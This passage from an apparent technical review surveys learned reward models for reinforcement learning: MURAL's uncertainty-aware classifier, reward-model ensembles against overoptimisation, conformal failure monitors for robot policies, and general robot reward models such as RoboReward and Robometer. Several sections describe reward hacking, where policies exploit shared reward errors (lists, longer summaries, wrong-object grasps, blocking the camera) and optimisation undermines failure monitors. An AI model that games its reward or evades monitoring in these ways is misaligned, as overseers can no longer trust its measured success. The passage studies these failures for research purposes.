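Li and colleagues mainly compared MURAL with VICE, which they ran with and without the usual smoothing methods, mixup and weight decay. Another baseline learned how many steps separate each state from the goal (the *dynamical distance*) and received the true goal state. They also trained policies with a sparse true reward, with a reward based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and with two existing methods that reward curiosity or novelty.

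In Li and colleagues' learning curves, MURAL learned all seven tasks, outperformed the earlier methods on each, and did as well as the distance-based reward or better. They note that several baselines appeared to make progress when measured by average distance to the goal, but many of these policies were stuck and never completed the task.

The most informative baseline combined VICE with a separate novelty bonus. In the mazes, this bonus used exact visit counts, which an ordinary agent in a continuous space doesn't have. For the arm tasks, it used *random network distillation*, which treats a state as new if a network can't yet predict another network's output for it. This baseline had a success classifier and a reward for exploring, as MURAL does, but performed worse. Adding a bonus to a classifier with a sharp boundary makes the agent explore, but doesn't better guide it toward success.

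An ablation supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained the meta-NML classifier only on the policy's states and added its output to the score of an ordinary success classifier. This version performed poorly, so the classifier needs the success examples to direct exploration. In a second ablation, they omitted the meta-training but still took one gradient step per label, and results were much worse. Ordinary starting parameters evidently don't adapt well enough in one step.

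By the end of training, MURAL's agent had visited around 70% of the state space, concentrating on states nearer the success examples. Searching that much would be slow on a physical robot, but VICE's agent covered much less and got stuck.

To test MURAL without the help of generalisation, Li and colleagues divided the zigzag maze into a 16-by-16 grid and shuffled the coordinates. Neighbouring cells no longer had similar coordinates, so the success examples couldn't be used to infer the direction of the goal. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, as expected from the count theorem, while VICE failed. But MURAL learned better in the original maze, so both the bonus and the slope towards the goal contribute to its performance.

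In another test, the agent started in the middle of a maze with five success examples on the left. Five regions on the right, closer to the start, had a true reward that the examples didn't show. The MURAL agent first headed left but kept exploring in both directions, found the hidden rewards and then concentrated on them. The VICE agent went only left. MURAL's wider exploration is useful if the person's examples are incomplete. It also shows that the examples don't confine the agent to the outcomes the person had in mind.

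### False positives by design

MURAL gives an unfamiliar failure a reward of about 0.5, so it deliberately creates false positives that the policy can exploit wherever data is lacking. This can work because the reward is trained alongside the policy, and visiting an unfamiliar state makes it familiar.

In the earlier example, a failure is 10 steps away and a real success 40 steps away, with a discount factor of 0.98 and a single reward on arrival. If the failure is unseen, its return is $0.82 \times 0.5 = 0.41$. If the success has the balanced score of 0.77, its return is $0.45 \times 0.77 \approx 0.34$, so the policy first goes to the failure. Once the dataset includes one visit there, the failure's reward falls to 1/3 and its return to 0.27, so the policy goes to the success instead.

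With a frozen reward, the failure would keep its score of 0.5, and the policy would go there every time. Methods that use reward-model ensembles often penalize uncertainty rather than reward it.

Even with co-training, each unfamiliar state near the start can distract the policy at least once. A maze has a limited number of distinguishable places, so the distractions run out. With camera images, a moving shadow or a person walking past could keep producing unfamiliar states. None of the seven tasks used images. According to the survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), MURAL's limitations include the computation it requires, its need for success examples, and the fact that it still has to be extended to tasks where the agent has only visual input or sees only part of the state.

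The robot hand has 16 joints, but the classifier receives only the object's position. If it also received the joint positions, the hand could reach states that are new to the classifier by moving its fingers without touching the object. Li and colleagues gave the baselines the same restricted input, so the comparison is fair, but a person had to know which part of the state was relevant, and a camera doesn't provide that part separately.

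None of these experiments measures exploitation directly. A direct test would plot the learned reward against the true reward during training and look for policies that raise the learned reward without raising the true one. The nearest evidence is that VICE's agent in the maze stayed close to the goal in straight-line distance but failed to reach it. MURAL's success rates show that any similar errors didn't prevent it from completing these tasks, but not how often its policies were drawn to false positives along the way, or what would happen if a false positive closely resembled the success examples. In that case $G$ would be large too, and additional visits would lower the reward slowly.

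### Choosing practice goals with the same classifier

*Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) also uses a meta-NML classifier, but to choose intermediate goals for practice. Its method, OUTPACE, trains a policy that can aim for any goal it is given. The practice goals come from states the agent has already reached and gradually move towards the success examples.

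They first define uncertainty from the CNML score $p$ as

$$1 - |1 - 2p|,$$

which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0 at either extreme. Choosing goals by uncertainty alone wouldn't lead towards the success examples, so they add $4(p - 0.5)$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5. The sum then simplifies to $2p$ for every value of $p$. So this part of OUTPACE prefers the same states that MURAL would reward most.

The policy's reward comes from a separate function, which estimates the number of steps between states. If the classifier scores a familiar state too highly, the agent practises reaching an unhelpful goal for a while, but it gets no extra reward for staying in the states that the classifier overrates.

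Cho and colleagues report such mistakes in meta-NML, where numerical errors sometimes marked states near the start, or at the edges of explored regions, as uncertain. OUTPACE therefore also favours goals that take many steps to reach from the start. Without this term, the sequence of practice goals became unstable. Choosing goals only by the estimated number of steps also failed in most environments, because the goals could get stuck at a place wrongly estimated to be the farthest away. With both terms, OUTPACE outperformed earlier methods for choosing practice goals on six simulated tasks, again with five seeds and no camera images.

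This is the clearest published evidence that meta-NML's uncertainty estimates can be wrong in places the agent has already explored. In MURAL, the same error would raise the reward itself. Cho and colleagues also list the time needed to query the classifier as a remaining problem.

*Diversify & Conquer* (2023) has an almost identical training loop but uses several classifiers instead of CNML. It trains them on the success examples and the agent's experience, and uses their disagreement on unfamiliar states to choose the practice goals.

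*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) keeps exploration and success apart in the reward. A vision-language model judges whether an attempt completed the task, and a second term rewards the agent for following a generated video of the task. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = r_{\text{expl},t} + \lambda R_{\text{succ}},$$

where $R_{\text{succ}}$ is the model's verdict on the whole attempt. Unlike in MURAL, a designer can see how much of a policy's reward came from exploring, and can reduce that part without changing the test for success. The policy still maximises the sum, though, so an attempt that resembles the video can earn reward even if it never completes the task.

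## Reward-model ensembles: penalising uncertainty instead of rewarding it

MURAL can reward uncertainty because data from the states the policy visits corrects its classifier. A frozen reward is not corrected this way, so subtracting the uncertainty is safer than adding it.

CNML is one way to measure the uncertainty. A more common way is to train an *ensemble*, a set of models for the same task, and use their disagreement as the estimate. Suppose three success classifiers score an unfamiliar state 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and a familiar one 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50. The standard deviation is 0.29 for the unfamiliar state and 0.04 for the familiar one.

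| Reward | Unfamiliar state | Familiar state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The bonus leads the policy to the unfamiliar state. If the reward is frozen, that state keeps its value of 0.79 even if it is a failure. With the penalty or the minimum, the policy prefers the familiar state from the start.

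The penalty also steers the policy away from real successes on which the classifiers disagree, such as a book in a slot that none of the photographs show. It suits some learners better than others. For an arm that starts from random motion, the classifiers probably agree about the starting states and the photographed successes, but disagree about many of the states in between. Penalising those states could remove the gradual rise in reward that would guide the arm. A language model usually gives some good answers before reinforcement learning begins, so it starts closer to success. The main tests of the penalty used language models.

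### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before its true performance drops. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained much smaller *proxy* reward models on these choices, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimised policies against a proxy alone and treated the gold score as the true reward.

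They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, involves no training: the language model writes $n$ answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the original policy's score set to 0, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

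$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and can also vary with the proxy's size and training data. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to 0 at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 answers per prompt. Choosing among more answers lowers the gold score, although the proxy score continues to rise. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to 0 at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

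Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so its fit beyond $n = 1{,}000$ was a prediction. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, and that later research has often not examined how far a given set of comparisons allows a policy to move from the original policy.

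A KL penalty did little in these experiments. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.)

Part of the loss comes from simple noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Then the share of any gain in proxy score that is real is

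$$\frac{\text{Var(true score)}}{\text{Var(true score)} + \text{Var(error)}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy score is real. Under these assumptions, the true score would still rise whenever the proxy score did. Since the gold score fell, the proxies' errors must have broken these assumptions, for instance by being larger in answers unlike the training data.

### Five reward models instead of one

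In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated this set-up with open models and five proxies instead of one. The five trained on the same data and differed only in random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. People often disagree about which answer is better, so in some runs Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels.

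They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance,

$$\bar R - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2.$$

Taking the mean should reduce independent noise. In the example where half of the gain was real, averaging five scores with independent errors divides the error variance by five, which raises the real share to $1/1.2$, or 83%. But one very high score can still pull the mean up. If the ensemble uses the minimum instead, it won't overrate an answer as long as at least one member doesn't.

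In best-of-n, all three methods improved the final gold score over the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score eventually started to fall with the mean when labels were noisy, but it never did with the minimum or the variance penalty, even at 12,500 answers per prompt.

Overoptimisation was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single proxy, stopping it took a weight of 0.2, which also considerably limited the policy's improvement. The ensemble and the KL penalty probably complement each other because the ensemble lowers the reward for answers on which its models disagree, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards answers that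 all five models overrate.

The variance among the five scores is the most direct evidence for the mechanism. When the policy trained on the mean score with noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5 times, so training had moved the policy towards answers on which the members' scores differed more. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

The right $\lambda$ in this formula depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. A value that suits a reward model may therefore not suit a success classifier. Coste and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best for best-of-n, with scores that weren't limited to a fixed range. The scores in the table are probabilities, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 0.457 for the unfamiliar state and 0.449 for the familiar one, so the policy would still prefer the unfamiliar state.

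The reward models in these experiments were frozen, and Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles help as much when the reward model is retrained on new data. An uncertainty penalty could even hinder retraining by keeping the policy from producing the answers that people most need to label.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, and Coste and colleagues' five proxies all started from the same one. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and made five reward models from each language model. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared a language model with ensembles whose members didn't.

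On held-out data from the original distribution, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed much more about answers chosen by optimisation. Two reward models built on different language models ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models built on the same language model agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's top-ranked answers.

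Diversity among the reward models helped modestly. In a summarisation task with best-of-n, a T5-XXL reward model, larger than those in the ensembles, compared the chosen summaries with the original policy's. It preferred the chosen summaries in 85.3% of cases for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a language model and 90% for an ensemble whose members did not. Taking the mean of the scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse. This differs from Coste and colleagues' result, perhaps because their reward models were smaller and their labels noisier. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the cautious methods did slightly better with smaller reward models.

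(Taking a minimum needs an extra step when reward models learn from comparisons. Comparisons fix only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so one member could score every answer to that prompt 3 points higher than another does. Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls the scores towards zero. Success classifiers don't have this problem, since their scores are probabilities.)

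Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the members shared. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data but roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training on the ensemble's reward. In a summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries avoided errors by becoming shorter and leaving out numbers. In each case, every member gave the new style a high reward. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

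Suppose, in the noise calculation, that half of each member's error variance comes from an error common to all five. Averaging leaves that half unchanged and divides the rest by five, so the real share of the gain is $1/1.6$, or 63%, instead of 83%. Adding members can't raise it above 67%. Disagreement between members reflects only the errors they don't share, so penalising it can't remove the common error.

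The choice of negatives could produce this kind of error in a success classifier. In the earlier mug example, a classifier whose negatives came from random motion scored a mug at the rim 0.91. Five classifiers trained on the same data would all converge to 0.91, because that is the correct score given those negatives, so there would be no disagreement to penalise. An ensemble of the three classifiers in that table, each trained with different negatives, would do better. They score the rim 0.91, 0.14 and 0.91, and a mug squarely on the coaster 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50. The minimum is 0.14 for the rim and 0.50 for the coaster, which ranks them correctly. For robots, varying the negatives may therefore matter more than varying the random seed.

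The judge can share the ensemble's errors too. The T5-XXL judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different language model as the judge, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse. A true reward therefore also has to be independent of the data used to train the learned reward.

Later research has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network and reports gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which small sets of added weights (LoRA) gave better protection than separate output layers, and other work that averages the weights of several reward models into one. It also discusses reward models that combine specialised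 subnetworks. These savings reduce diversity, because members that share most of a network are likely to share more errors, and averaging models into one leaves no separate predictions to compare.

### A threshold for failure with a guarantee

An ensemble's disagreement, such as a standard deviation of 0.29, doesn't translate into a chance of being wrong. Some recent work on robots aims for scores that come with a guarantee or a tested probability. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies that follow instructions. A small network takes the VLA model's internal features during an attempt and outputs a failure score. It learns from complete attempts labelled only as successes or failures.

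The alarm threshold comes from *conformal prediction*. A simplified version works as follows:

1. Take the average curve of the failure score over time from some successful attempts.
2. For each of 19 other successful attempts, record the largest amount by which its score rises above that curve.
3. Sort the 19 amounts, and set the threshold at the average curve plus the 18th smallest.

If a new successful attempt is *exchangeable* with the 19, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely, its amount has a 2 in 20 chance of being one of the two largest. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 10%, however good or bad the failure score is.

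For the same reason, the guarantee is weak. A detector that gives every attempt the same score never raises an alarm, so it satisfies the guarantee while missing every failure. A 10% false-alarm rate also does not mean that 90% of alarms are correct. If 90 of 100 attempts succeed, up to 9 of those successes may trigger false alarms on average. With 9 false alarms, even a detector that catches all 10 failures is correct in only 10 of its 19 alarms.

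Experiments are needed to measure how well the score separates failures from successes. A common measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random failure gets a higher failure score than a random success, so guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks absent from training, SAFE reached 78% and the best alternative 74%. However, the threshold came from attempts at familiar tasks, so exchangeability was already doubtful in these tests.

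In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under larger changes, such as clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. They then added attempts with deliberate changes of this kind to the training and calibration data. The table gives results for two VLA models on a physical arm. The F1 score, averaged here over nine alarm settings, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

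| Detector | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$-FAST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm on every attempt | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The added data helped with both models. But with $\pi_0$, both detectors had much lower F1 scores than a detector that always raises an alarm. F1 favours constant alarms when failures are common, so these scores don't mean the detectors are useless. But they suggest that a threshold set in one situation can fail badly in another, even with the same policy.

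### VLAConf: from familiarity to a probability of success

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an attempt in progress will succeed. It first measures how familiar each step is, using only successful demonstrations. Every step in the demonstrations gets a list of random coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1, and a small network is trained to predict the list from the VLA model's features. Because the flips are random, the best prediction for a situation that occurs $n$ times is the average of its $n$ lists. The square of an average of $n$ coin flips is $1/n$ on average, so a large output means an unfamiliar situation.

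The technique came from exploration in reinforcement learning, where a large $1/n$ earns a bonus. Huang and colleagues reverse the sign and treat a large $1/n$ as evidence that the robot will fail. They assume that states more common in successful demonstrations are more likely to lead to success.

A second stage uses *Platt scaling* to turn the averaged score $u$ into a probability, $\text{sigmoid}(-\alpha u + \beta)$. It fits only $\alpha$ and $\beta$, using attempts labelled as successes or failures. The calibration is therefore empirical, with no guarantee like that of conformal prediction.

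The simulated tests give a practical example of the constant classifier that is perfectly calibrated but useless. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, and the Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probability.

| Prediction | Calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC for failures |
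| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same average success rate every time | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the same VLA model's features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

Ranking matters more than calibration when choosing a basis for a reward. VLAConf is by far the best of the three at ranking failures, although it has the highest calibration error. The constant has the lowest calibration error, but it gives every attempt the same score.

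The results on a physical arm are weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. Over 151 attempts, VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck into a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's observed success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. That prediction relies on hindsight for the first two tasks, but the arm folded the towel in exactly half of its attempts, and anyone with no information could have predicted 0.5.

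VLAConf's calibration errors also stayed low, between 0.02 and 0.043, in simulated tests with changed lighting, layouts and objects. But Huang and colleagues refitted the Platt scaling on labelled attempts from each changed set of tasks, so these figures don't show that the original calibration would have stayed accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also warns against generalising from a low average error in one setting, because calibration varied with the model, the tasks and the moment in the attempt.

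### Training a policy on the confidence score

SAFE, SAFECAST and VLAConf keep the policy fixed, so none tests what happens when a policy optimises the score. The guarantees would probably stop being useful in that case.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for any attempt that ends without an alarm. Before training, 50 of 100 attempts succeed, and 45 of those raise no alarm. Of the 50 failures, 5 raise no alarm, so 90% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If one kind of undetected failure is easy to repeat, such as carefully picking up the wrong cup, training can make it more common until nearly every rewarded attempt is a failure. The conformal guarantee may still hold, because it limits false alarms on successes and the policy now produces almost no successes.

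We could calibrate on failures instead, and choose a threshold that at most 10% of them pass. But that limit would hold only for failures exchangeable with the old ones, and training makes the failures that pass more common. Labelling new attempts and resetting the threshold would restore the guarantee for the current policy, until further training changed it. Repeating this would in effect be co-training the reward, with a person supplying labels in every round.

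Monitors that read the policy's own features have to be refitted for each policy, as Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods. Reinforcement learning produces a new policy at every update. Training could also raise the reward by changing the features the monitor reads, while the arm keeps failing in the same way. Taking the features from a frozen copy of the original VLA model would prevent this, but the monitor would still have all the errors of a fixed classifier.

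VLAConf's score is safer to use for deciding when to ask for help. In one simulated test, Huang and colleagues gave brief expert assistance in the 10% of attempts with the highest estimated risk, and the success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. They chose these attempts after seeing each one in full, so a robot deciding in real time might do worse. When the score is used this way, an error wastes one request or misses one failure, and the policy doesn't learn to repeat the mistake. Liang and colleagues argue more generally that the harder a policy optimises against a reward model, the more accurate the model has to be.

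## RoboReward and Robometer: general reward models for robots

Methods such as VICE-RAQ train a separate success classifier for each task. A *general reward model* replaces these classifiers with a single vision-language model. Given a video of a robot and an instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster", it scores how well the robot carried out the instruction. FLO needed five success examples for a new task, but a general reward model needs none, because the instruction describes the task.

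Early general reward models measured how closely a camera image matched a sentence, according to the survey by Liang and colleagues. Recent ones train on recordings of many robots and tasks. They still need negative examples, but most robot recordings are successful demonstrations.

### Making failures out of successes

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade finished attempts from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task changed. A 3 means the attempt made good progress but broke a major requirement or several smaller ones. A 4 means it missed one minor requirement, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

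RoboReward bases its choice of a five-level progress scale on an experiment with three simulated tasks. A vision-language model was fine-tuned on the simulator's labels, and its output served as the reward for training policies. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, whether the predictions were continuous or had five levels. Policies did much worse when the model predicted only success or failure. People can also apply five grades more consistently than a continuous scale.

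For real robots, most of the videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations. Lee and colleagues gave each sampled demonstration a 5 and then made failures from it in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Language models wrote these instructions and checked the grades.
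- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot stops partway through the task.

A negative example is therefore a video paired with an instruction it doesn't match, so the same video can be a success in one pair and a failure in another. Lee and colleagues also added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored attempts by real robot policies, including natural failures. These recordings made up about a sixth of the 45,072 training examples.

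The RoboReward paper measures error as the average distance between the predicted and the correct grade. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole test set, but fell from 0.806 to 0.797 on the RoboArena videos alone.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn about failures in general from RoboArena, because it covers only one robot platform. But the failures in the rest of the test set were manufactured by the same two methods as those in the training data. The large improvement may therefore come partly from the model getting better at recognising manufactured failures, and the RoboArena result doesn't suggest that training on them helps with natural ones.

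### Twenty-two models and two robot tasks

Lee and colleagues compared 22 vision-language models on 2,831 test videos. The table shows the average error for some of the models. The two RoboReward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, are both built on Qwen3-VL.

| Model | All test videos | RoboArena videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
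| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without RoboReward's training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The RoboArena column is the fairer comparison. For the other videos, GPT-5 mini helped plan the false instructions and checked every grade, and a human reviewer saw its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each example. This probably favours GPT-5 mini, and also RoboReward, which trained on grades from the same process. On RoboArena, RoboReward's training lowered the 8B model's error by only 0.08. Even RoboReward 8B was unreliable on some robots, with an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot.

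They then used the models to provide rewards for a real robot arm. The arm started with a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks, and it received one reward at the end of each attempt. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
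| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly improved the policy on both tasks. It did worse than the person's rewards, but the difference could be due to chance, since 20 trials can't reliably separate 50% from 75%. Gemini Robotics-ER made errors in both directions, giving a 5 when the drawer was still closed and a 2 when the robot had opened it. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the first video, it described the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box, which the video did not clearly show.

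In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of policies trained on it. This seems to conflict with the earlier argument that held-out accuracy gives little protection once a policy starts to optimise the reward. The difference may be due to their training method, DSRL, which leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns only which random noise to feed into it. The robot therefore mostly varies movements it already knew, so its attempts stay fairly similar to those in the held-out set. The correlation also comes from versions of one model on three tasks, so it may not hold across different models.

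### Learning from comparisons

RoboReward grades a finished attempt. *Robometer* describes a model with three outputs, which also scores an attempt while it is in progress:

- *Progress* is a number from 0 to 1 for each frame.
- *Success* is the probability, at each frame, that the task is complete.
- *Preference* is the probability that the first of two videos does the task better than the second.

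In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the progress target for frame $t$ is simply

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

This doesn't work for a failed attempt, because a robot that drops the mug halfway is not at 100% when the video ends. Someone would have to label each frame by hand. But a successful attempt is always better than a failed one at the same task, so Robometer can learn from failures by comparing them with successes, without extra labelling.

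Robometer trains on three kinds of video comparison. The first pairs attempts at the same task that had different outcomes. The second pairs videos of different tasks under one instruction, and the video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress target of 0. The third uses a successful video with part of it played backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work and the progress targets fall accordingly. Both videos in a pair have the same number of frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality. Training minimises the sum of the losses for the model's three outputs, using over a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

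The table shows what the comparisons added on videos from new scenes. Both correlations run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Correlation of progress with time, successful videos | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

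The first column hardly changes, although the quality of the ranking of attempts doubles. A reward model can put the frames of a successful attempt in the right order and still barely distinguish success from failure. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 on the ranking measure, and Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. Much of Robometer's lead therefore comes from its larger dataset.

### Rewarding the wrong object

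The Robometer experiments also used DSRL to train a real arm, this time with a reward at every step. The reward model detected when an attempt had succeeded and should end. On a one-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, and RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The attempt then ended with a high reward, so training reinforced the mistake. The larger version of RoboReward had been the most accurate of the 22 models.

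The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, since Lee and colleagues designed it to grade finished attempts and here it scored unfinished ones. With 20 trials per result, the difference between 85% and 55% could be due to chance, though the difference between 70% and 20% is unlikely to be. *Robometer* acknowledges that its model can miss rare failures and can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the effect is visible.

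### Four tests on natural failures

Liang and colleagues' benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, checks whether a score follows the state of the task or only the usual signs of progress. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. People marked when each part of a task was completed and when it was undone. The benchmark includes four tests:

1. *Motion without effect.* The robot goes through the right movements, but nothing happens. It wipes the table with an empty gripper, for example, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
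2. *Wrong object or destination.* The robot grasps, carries and releases something successfully, but the result doesn't match the instruction.
3. *A success later undone.* The robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over. The score should fall when this happens.
4. *A hidden view.* The camera doesn't show what is needed to judge the task, so the right response is to report that the evidence is insufficient.

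The comparison covered 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and recent general-purpose models. Their final scores were often useful. When several attempts at a task differed in how complete they were, the attempt that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Full successes were about twice as common as average among the tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest.

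The models differed widely on the first two tests. Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol scored few failures as high as a typical success, while some other specialised models, including VLAC-Cut, scored at least half of them that high.

Detecting setbacks was much harder. Liang and colleagues compared the scores at one-second intervals with the true state of the task, leaving out intervals in which the state didn't change. The task state improved in about nine in ten of the remaining intervals. The table shows how well some models detected the setbacks in the rest. The last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

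| Evaluator, one camera | Predicted setbacks that were real | Real setbacks detected | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 74% | 24% | 0.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given two frames at a time | 33% | 36% | 0.34 |
| VLAC-Cut | 28% | 27% | 0.27 |
| Robometer | 18% | 26% | 0.21 |
| RoboReward 4B | 21% | 4% | 0.07 |
| Predicting a setback every time | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |

The best F1 score was 0.37, and Robometer scored only slightly higher than a rule that always predicts a setback. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse for this purpose, and its output stayed the same in about three quarters of the intervals. The figures may overstate the models' performance, because they exclude false alarms during intervals without change.

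How well the models detected setbacks depended on the kind of setback. General-purpose models detected drops more often than chance, given how often they predicted setbacks overall, but barely beat chance on objects placed in the wrong location. A drop looks like a setback in any task, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. Robometer did better on successes that were later undone, detecting more than half of them.

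The training data probably explain the rest. In successful demonstrations, progress rises with elapsed time, and Robometer's target, $t/T$, defines progress as the fraction of time elapsed. Training on reversed videos teaches the model to lower its score, but a real drop doesn't look like a lift played backwards. Liang and colleagues found that when time and the state of the task diverged, most evaluators' scores followed time.

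### No way to report a hidden view

More than a third of the single-camera views in the benchmark showed only part of the evidence or too little to judge the task. Nearly every model became less accurate with a poorer view of the same attempt. None of the 27 evaluators had a way to report that its view was insufficient. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most models that compared two frames still reported progress.

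This leaves open one of the oldest ways to exploit a camera-based reward, which is to block the camera. Giving a blocked view a low score wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a robot may have to pass its arm in front of the camera to finish the task. If the model could output "cannot tell", the training system could wait for a better view or use another camera. Liang and colleagues found that extra cameras helped some models. They tested five models that could take separate camera views with three synchronised cameras, and for these a poor main view plus two others worked better than a good main view alone.

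ProgressLM, another reward model in their survey, can mark a question as unanswerable, but it does so when the video doesn't match a reference demonstration, which is a different problem from a hidden view.

### The same attempt in different words

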